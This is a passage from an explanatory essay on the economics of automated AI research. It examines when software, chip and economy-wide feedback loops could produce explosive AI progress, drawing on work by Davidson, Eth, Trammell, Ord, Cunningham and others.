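The analyst's forecast is almost right for the first five years, because the effective exponent describes the field correctly as long as hardware keeps its old pace relative to software. A company whose progress accelerated during those years could not tell from the acceleration alone whether it was heading for an explosion or for 32%.

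In the last column, nothing offsets the fishing-out, so the reciprocal of the growth rate rises by 0.25 a year. It goes from 1/0.224 = 4.46 to 9.46 after 20 years, which means the growth rate falls from 22.4% to 10.6%. Software still becomes 20 times better over those 20 years.

Own-field returns above 1 restore the explosion. If β were 0.8 instead of 1.25, r would be 1.25 and the exponent on A would be +0.2. Starting from growth of 22.4% a year, software would then become infinite after about 22 years even if hardware did not improve, and after about 13 years if hardware improved 16% a year.

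Holding c fixed while H rises is a simplification, since a company would also run its AI researchers on the better chips. If c grew 16% a year as well, software growth would settle at (16% + 8%) / 0.25 = 96% a year. That is three times as fast, but growth would still be steady, and people in the chip industry would still determine its rate.

### The case for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's report on automated AI research that software improvements alone could lead to explosive AI progress. They consider AI systems that can do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new systems. Soon after such systems exist, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers today. Progress would therefore speed up suddenly, whatever the value of r.

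Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. If so, the first systems able to automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any additional computers.

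The assumption that the stock of computers is fixed is central to the argument, because sceptics usually object that chips cannot improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. It is also why the argument uses software's exponent instead of the whole economy's. The β of 3.4 for the American economy reflects farming, construction and many other industries that the new AI researchers would not work on.

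The initial jump in growth matters a great deal, even in the pessimistic version of the example. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten. With λ = 1, growth rises from 22.4% to 224% a year. If own-field returns are 0.8 and hardware keeps improving 16% a year, growth then falls to 75% after five years and continues falling toward 32%. But software becomes about 390 times better in those five years, which would have taken nearly 27 years at the old pace. The size of the jump depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, ten times as much effort would speed up progress only about threefold.

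### How much of the record belongs to software

Eth and Davidson need to know the returns to software research when chips aren't improving. The progress they measured happened while chips and other sciences were advancing, so it probably overstates what software research can achieve alone.

In the example, hardware supplied 6.4 of the 22.4 percentage points of software growth, or 29%. That share is an assumption, but an inflow of the same size would lower the median estimates by Erdil and colleagues almost to 1 for computer vision and well below 1 for linear programming.

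In a comment quoted in the online discussion of Forethought's report, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of those estimates, takes the similar pace of software and hardware progress, which Hanson also noticed, as evidence that the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Davidson replied that the two would be hard to separate, partly because computing used for experiments is difficult to distinguish from computing used to train and run models.

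The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. Natalia Coelho, in the same discussion, cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for labour and capital, and a commenter proposes them as a starting point for software research. Suppose computing has two-thirds of the weight in research, as in the calculation for OpenAI, and the supply of experiments is fixed. Then even an unlimited number of AI researchers would multiply effective research effort by only 1.4 at the lower elasticity and 15 at the higher one, so progress would jump and then dwindle.

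These ceilings assume that better software does not make experiments cheaper. Forethought's main answer to the shortage of computing is that it does. How much difference this makes is easiest to see in the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. There, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by a third of a per cent, and 1% more experiments raise it by two-thirds of a per cent. If software that is 1% better also lets a company run s% more experiments on the same chips, research effort rises by (1 + 2s)/3 per cent. Explosive growth then requires

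r > 3 / (1 + 2s)

If the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, r has to be above 3. If it falls half as fast as software improves, r has to be above 1.5, and the threshold returns to 1 only if it falls as fast as software improves. So the fixed supply of chips may be a bigger problem for the argument than the exact estimate of r. Forethought's reply is plausible for experiments on small models, which need less compute as training becomes more efficient. It is weaker if researchers have to test ideas at the largest scale available.

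### When missing inflows might not matter

A backlog of unused ideas from other fields could postpone the loss of inflows. Suppose the outside 29% consists of published ideas instead of chips, with 20 years' worth still unused. After a tenfold jump in effort, the apparent returns of 1.12 continue to apply, and the analyst's forecast stays accurate, for as long as the backlog lasts. Growth climbs from 224% to almost 380% a year in about 20 months, by which time software is nearly 130 times better. Then the backlog runs out, returns fall to the own-field value of 0.8, and growth halves in about 15 months. The backlog argument does not apply to chips that factories have not yet made.

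AI systems might also supply some of the missing knowledge themselves. Mathematics is the likeliest case, because proving theorems requires no factories and few experiments. Strictly speaking, this is no longer automation of software alone, but the same system could do both jobs. To sustain an explosion in the example, the help from mathematics would have to offset the gap of 0.25 between β and λ:

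φ_ij × (growth of mathematics / growth of software) > 0.25

With φ_ij = 0.5, mathematics would have to advance at least half as fast as software. But AI researchers make little direct use of recent mathematics, so φ_ij is probably much smaller. If it were 0.1, mathematics would have to advance more than 2.5 times as fast as software, which seems unlikely during a software boom. Automating mathematics could therefore help but still not be enough.

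Finally, the burst of progress may be too short for inflows to make much difference. After a tenfold jump with own-field returns of 0.8, software becomes 6.3 times better in the first year if hardware keeps improving and 5.9 times better if it stops. Hardware progress therefore matters little for predicting how capable AI will be a year after automation, provided the existing computers are enough for the research. After five years, software is about 390 times better if hardware keeps improving and 209 times better if it stops.

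Own-field returns matter more than inflows over such a period. If hardware stays fixed, with the same tenfold jump, a 100-fold improvement takes 3.9 years if r is 0.8 and 1.3 years if r is 1.25. Software must have some maximum efficiency, but the worry, according to a reply in the discussion of Forethought's report, is that this limit is very far away. If it were only 100-fold away, software would reach it within four years for either value of r, and whether progress exploded or fizzled would mainly affect how much time people had to react.

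### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues study automated AI research by breaking the feedback from AI to AI research into separate links and asking how strong it is overall. Two of them explain the approach in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a research organisation that measures how capable AI systems are. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers use it for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. They test instead whether the feedback produces "self-sustaining acceleration".

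They consider the link from AI capabilities to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain. The example counts only how many AI researchers the computers can run, but better software may also make those researchers better. If a 1% improvement in software raised effective research effort by m%, growth would explode when m × r is above 1, where r is the own-field returns to research. With r at 0.8, m would have to be above 1.25. A modest gain in the quality of AI researchers could therefore outweigh the loss of hardware's contribution, but difficulty in turning general ability into useful research could lower m.

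METR's note lists several reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power to train and run models. The two economists do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their parameter estimates very loose and a first draft, and say AI companies could release far more of the data needed to improve them.

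The loop could also weaken because a huge population of AI researchers may not find enough to do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard equation has no such limit. In that equation, extra researchers add less and less when λ is below 1, but enough of them could still make technology double in ten minutes. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity that fast, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several successive rounds.

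AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an early example. In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of the available effort and the amount that parallelization technology can make usable.

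Growth then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling limits research from the start in the version of the example with own-field returns of 1.25 and fixed hardware.

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% improvement in software | Result, starting from 22.4% growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | Infinite after 22 years, as without a ceiling |
| 0.9% | Infinite after 45 years |
| 0.8% | Steady growth of 22.4% a year |
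| Less than 0.8% | Growth slows down |

The past record can therefore rule out an explosion but not confirm one. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the loop does not explode on a fixed stock of computers in Trammell's model either. If software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly parallelization technology advances. There is little historical evidence on this because, in Trammell's view, a lack of researchers has usually held progress back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them.

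Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AI could greatly raise the limits of parallel work at once. They might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as speeding up the training of the small language model NanoGPT. This test would separate the limits of parallel work from fishing-out better than historical data can, because the problem would be equally fresh for every team.

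Time also limits the loop in a way the usual equation ignores, because an improvement helps produce the next one only after researchers have built it into a working system. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so technology cannot become infinite in finite time, however high r is.

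Technology becomes infinite only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so technology does not become infinite in a finite period.

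In the example with own-field returns of 1.25, the continuous equation reaches infinity after about 22 years. If each cycle of the feedback loop takes six months, software is instead improving by about 80% every half-year at that point. Growth is still faster than exponential, but software never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson discuss AI systems that shorten their own training, though they do not suggest this could continue indefinitely. In Ord's scenario, progress accelerates while generation times fall, then grows exponentially at a much higher rate than today, then levels off as software approaches its limits.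 He adds that this would not make the process safe, because even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's analysis also makes any measured r a weaker basis for forecasting. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the returns at every future level of technology, but data cover only a finite range. For example, in the search model with exponentially distributed ideas, β keeps rising, so a field can start above the threshold and later fall below it. Ord treats returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that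 follows.

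## What happens if several fields are automated together

If AI systems can do software research, companies will probably also use them to design chips, help with other kinds of research and do ordinary office work. All of these uses can in turn help improve AI. Davidson and colleagues built an applied version of their network model to work out how much automation would make growth explosive. The model has three kinds of research (AI software, hardware quality and research in general) and an economy whose output pays for more computers.

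In the calibration, AI would have to do nearly all software research to set off an explosion through software alone. If AI did the same share of every activity, 13% would be enough. The difference comes mostly from hardware, so the result depends heavily on how far the historical returns to chip research can be trusted.

### How more AI labour leads to still more

The amount of work that AI systems can do, or AI labour, depends on three things:

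AI labour = S × H × spending on computers

S is the level of software, measured as work done per unit of computing, and H is the quality of hardware, measured as computing per dollar. A 1% rise in any of the three gives 1% more AI labour.

People and AI share the work in each activity. If AI does a share f of the tasks, total effort is proportional to

(human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

so 1% more AI labour raises effort by f%. At f = 0.2, for example, doubling AI labour raises effort by 15%.

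An initial 1% rise in AI labour then leads to a further rise by four routes:

| Route | Further rise in AI labour | In the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| AI does some ordinary work, and the extra output buys more computers | f_Y | f_Y × 1 |
| AI does some software research, so the same computers do more work | f_S·r_S | f_S × 1 |
| AI does some hardware research, so each dollar buys more computing | f_H·r_H | f_H × 5 |
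| AI does some general research, which raises output and buys more computers | f_A·r_A/(1 − α) | f_A × 0.53 |

Growth is explosive if the four add up to more than 1:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α) > 1

This is a special case of Proposition 1, the general condition on the strength of a network's loops. α is capital's share of national income. It enters the condition because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in machines and buildings, which raise output again. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.67%.

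Davidson and colleagues set r_S to about 1, in line with the estimates for software. They base their value for hardware (r_H = 5) on long-run data on chips, and their value for general research (r_A = 0.32) on long-run data on the American economy. They get the thresholds by division, so the 13% figure, for example, is 1 divided by 7.53, the sum of the four coefficients.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed for explosive growth |
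|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

The table omits general research because it could not cause an explosion by itself. Even if AI did all of it, the sum would be only 0.53. If AI did all ordinary work and no research, the sum would be exactly 1, which means fast but steady growth. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation reaches similar conclusions. It finds that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the review is not independent confirmation.

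### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of everything else. Technology becomes infinite within six years. The condition gives

1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.53) = 1.33

and hardware supplies 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds the threshold.

In practice, however, a 5% share makes the link weak. Hardware research effort rises with AI labour to the power 0.05, so a millionfold increase in AI labour only doubles it. The loop still works in theory because r_H is so high that doubling hardware research eventually makes hardware 32 times better. But much of the millionfold increase in AI labour has to come from software first.

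If software reached its maximum efficiency during the simulated explosion, its term would fall from 1 to zero. The other three routes add up to only 0.33, so growth would stop accelerating unless AI had by then automated at least 15% of the work in the other activities. The explosion therefore requires either a very high limit on software efficiency or further automation of the other activities. Further automation seems quite likely, since AI systems that had improved so much would probably automate more than 5% of that work.

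### Returns that already include inflows

The baseline sets the direct cross-field exponents to zero, so fields affect each other only by adding to AI labour. A better chip, for example, allows more AI researchers to run but does not make any researcher's experiments more informative. However, the values of r come from periods when software and chip researchers were receiving ideas and tools from other fields, so they are apparent returns, which may be higher than own-field returns.

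The next table shows how lower values change the thresholds. An r_S of 0.8 matches the earlier two-field example, and r_H falls to 2.5 if outside knowledge made chip researchers about 7% more productive every year. The last two rows use deliberately pessimistic values.

| r_S | r_H | Share needed if it is the same everywhere | Share needed elsewhere if AI does all software research |
|---|---|---|---|
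| 1 | 5 | 13% | just above zero |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 20% |

Own-field returns below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion through software alone, but a little automation elsewhere could make one possible again. Software research multiplies what other activities contribute, even though it cannot sustain its own growth. If r_S is 0.8, a 1% rise in AI labour from any other source improves software, which adds another 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, bringing the total rise to 5%.

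The speed of the explosion is more sensitive to r_S and r_H than the threshold is. With r_S = 0.8 and r_H = 2.5, the simulated 5% would be barely enough, and growth would at first accelerate very slowly. Even with r_H = 5, software progress would soon follow progress in the other activities, so growth would accelerate at the pace of chip development and economic growth. The six-year figure depends on software research being right at its own threshold.

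The value of r_H has another weakness, though it matters less than the possible inflows. The value describes transistor density, whereas H should measure computing per dollar. Computing per dollar has recently grown about 1.3-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than density did. If it had grown at that rate throughout the period of the chip data, r_H would be about 4.

Lowering r removes the inflows, but if hardware makes software researchers more productive, the model also needs a direct link between the two fields. Suppose the cross-field exponent from hardware to software is 0.5 and software's β is 1.25, as in the earlier example. Each 1% improvement in hardware then raises software by a further 0.5/1.25 = 0.4%, so hardware's term is multiplied by 1.4. With AI doing all software research, the share needed elsewhere falls from 3.1% to 2.3% if r_H is 5, and from 5% to 4% if it is 2.5. Links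 from software to hardware, or from general research to either field, would lower this share further.

The baseline makes two simplifications with opposite effects, since high values of r make an explosion look easier and missing links make it look harder. These effects roughly cancel if all fields speed up together, because each field then keeps receiving inflows at about the pace it did in the past. They do not cancel if software advances far ahead of the fields that supply it, as it does in the simulation. An r_S of 1 is therefore a better guide when fields are automated evenly than in the six-year scenario.

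Davidson and colleagues also point out that r_A includes gains from computing. Better computers have raised TFP, so the model counts some hardware progress twice, in r_H and in r_A. This has little effect on the threshold for even automation. If chips had provided 0.7 of the 1.5 percentage points of yearly TFP growth, r_A without them would be about 0.17, and the threshold would rise from 13.3% to 13.7%.

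### Tasks that AI cannot do

The formula for shared effort also assumes that more AI labour always raises effort by the same percentage, however scarce people become. In reality, the remaining human tasks could slow everything else down. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be hard to automate, but argue that their result still holds if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

To see what "fast enough" means, suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI does half of the tasks, and there is initially as much AI labour as human labour. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.5%. If AI labour grows 100-fold but AI takes over no new tasks, a further 1% increase raises effort by only 0.01%, which effectively breaks the loop.

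| AI labour, relative to human labour | Tasks AI must do for 1% more AI labour to add 0.5% | Tasks left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

In this example, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by roughly a factor of ten each time AI labour grows 100-fold. If 1% of tasks stayed with people permanently, research effort could never exceed 10,000 times what the same people would manage without AI. This cap rules out infinite growth but still allows an enormous acceleration. With a lower elasticity, the cap would be much lower, approaching 100 times when no task can substitute for another.

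Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and say that an explosion is possible "in principle" despite bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress. This caution is more notable because Davidson and Korinek are among the co-authors. The answer on bottlenecks gives a condition under which the result still holds, but whether AI will meet that condition is an open question.

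AI labour could also grow without becoming useful for more kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI may learn fastest where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and much of mathematics. In that case f_S could approach 1 while f_Y and f_A stayed close to zero, and the outcome would again depend mainly on software's own returns.

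### Loops that run through factories

The condition describes where growth ends up, but not how long each route takes to get there. Chan and colleagues focus on software because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The hardware equation ignores such delays. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the values behind r_H = 5, it implies that a sudden tenfold increase in chip research would raise transistor density about 14-fold in the first year. No chip industry could design new processes, build the machines for them and equip its factories that quickly. The historical returns come from four decades in which firms had time to do all of this, so they may be a poor guide to what a sudden surge in research would achieve.

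Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become infinite unless generation times shrink towards zero. This applies especially to hardware. If each hardware generation took two years to reach data centres, only three would fit into the simulated six years, and each would improve hardware by a finite amount. Progress could still become very fast, particularly in software, but the date at which the equations reach infinity would not mean much.

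Ord also notes that Davidson and colleagues model only efficiency, so better software gives them more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. He therefore regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. This partly offsets his objection about delays. But he doubts that current kinds of AI would succeed, even with unlimited computing, in areas where there is no clear way to rate an answer. That is also a reason to expect f to stay below 1 in some fields.

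The route through economic output has delays of its own, and it depends on people continuing to invest. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the stock of computing grows one-for-one with output, but they also list reasons it might not. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investment in AI could also outgrow what the economy can support if productivity rises too slowly. The same loop also exists inside a single AI company, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and it can work there long before AI visibly affects the whole economy.

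### How far today's automation reaches

AI companies may seem to have already passed the 13% threshold. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic, an AI company, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, AI systems also did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

Neither figure is f_S. In the model, f is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%, and code may account for only a small share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues show that this percentage equals AI's share of research costs if a company spends efficiently. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months,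 but the size of the share can't be worked out from its growth alone.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated the strength of the software loop from researchers' productivity. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. Three numbers go into the calculation:

- returns to software research of about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
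- a gain of about 6.5% in capabilities, on the scale they use, for each 1% improvement in algorithms
- the rise in research productivity from one more point on the index, which is the least certain of the three

The loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In early 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points by the time its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

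This calculation has the same problem with inflows as the network model, because dividing growth rates gives apparent returns. If own-field returns are 0.8, the threshold rises from 15% to about 19%.

The calculation also leaves out hardware and economic output, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower. The network condition can be used to estimate roughly what these could add. A gain of 9% per point means that 1% better software raises research effort by a little under 0.6%, so f_S is about 0.6. The other activities would then have to supply about 0.4, which would be possible if AI did 6 or 7% of the work in each of them. If AI had only doubled researchers' productivity, that share would have to be about 11%.

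That is still probably more than AI contributes in most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three. Automating 1% of hardware research counts as much toward the condition as automating 5% of ordinary work, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for hardware research.

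### Separate odds for software and chips

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* takes the loops one at a time. Besides the software loop, it considers one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which AI increases chip production. It gives rough odds that each would be enough to sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
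|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |

It concludes that overall progress is even more likely to accelerate, since all three loops can work together. If the three judgements were independent, the chance that at least one loop is strong enough would be about 96%. They are not independent, because all three loops involve the same AI systems and some of the same bottlenecks. However, several loops can also produce acceleration together when none could alone.

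The odds are judgements rather than model outputs, and they fit only partly with the calibration of Davidson and colleagues. A 50% chance for software roughly fits an r_S close to 1. But with r_H at 5, fully automated chip research would be five times as strong as necessary, so 65% looks low. The lower odds seem more reasonable to me than the high r_H, because chip technology could run into physical limits or lose the inflows that helped it in the past. Making more chips of an existing design needs few new ideas, which may be why chip production has the best odds even though it is likely to be the slowest loop.

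Forethought's piece draws on then-forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the network paper, so the two are not separate lines of evidence. The odds are about whether a loop could sustain acceleration once AI can do the research involved, while the network condition is about how much partial automation is enough when the loops run together. Neither gives a date for when this would happen.

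### Technology in general

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the exponent for the whole economy to assess whether AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. The whole economy's low returns to research are a sensible starting point here, because technological progress includes medicine, farming and energy as well as software.

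Low returns do not rule out such a compression. If research effort keeps growing 4.3% a year, as it has in the United States since the 1930s, it grows 74-fold in a century. With r at 0.3, this raises TFP about 3.6-fold. To fit the same progress into ten years, research must go ten times as fast at every stage. If λ is 1, effort must jump tenfold at the start and then grow 74-fold during the decade, reaching 740 times today's level. If λ is 0.5, the initial jump must be 100-fold and the final level 7,400 times today's.

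These are large numbers, but AI labour could reach them quickly. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, AI labour grows about tenfold a year. Once it matched all human researchers, it would take about three years to become 740 times as large and about four to become 7,400 times as large. The calculation treats research as thinking alone and leaves out slow experiments, clinical trials and construction, which would delay many of the results.

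It also takes the growth of AI labour as given. Whether software efficiency can keep tripling every year depends on the returns in software research and on what its supplier fields provide. The economy-wide exponent contains almost no information about either. An r of 0.3 can therefore help predict how much a given number of AI researchers would advance technology as a whole, but it is the wrong value for predicting how fast their number will grow.
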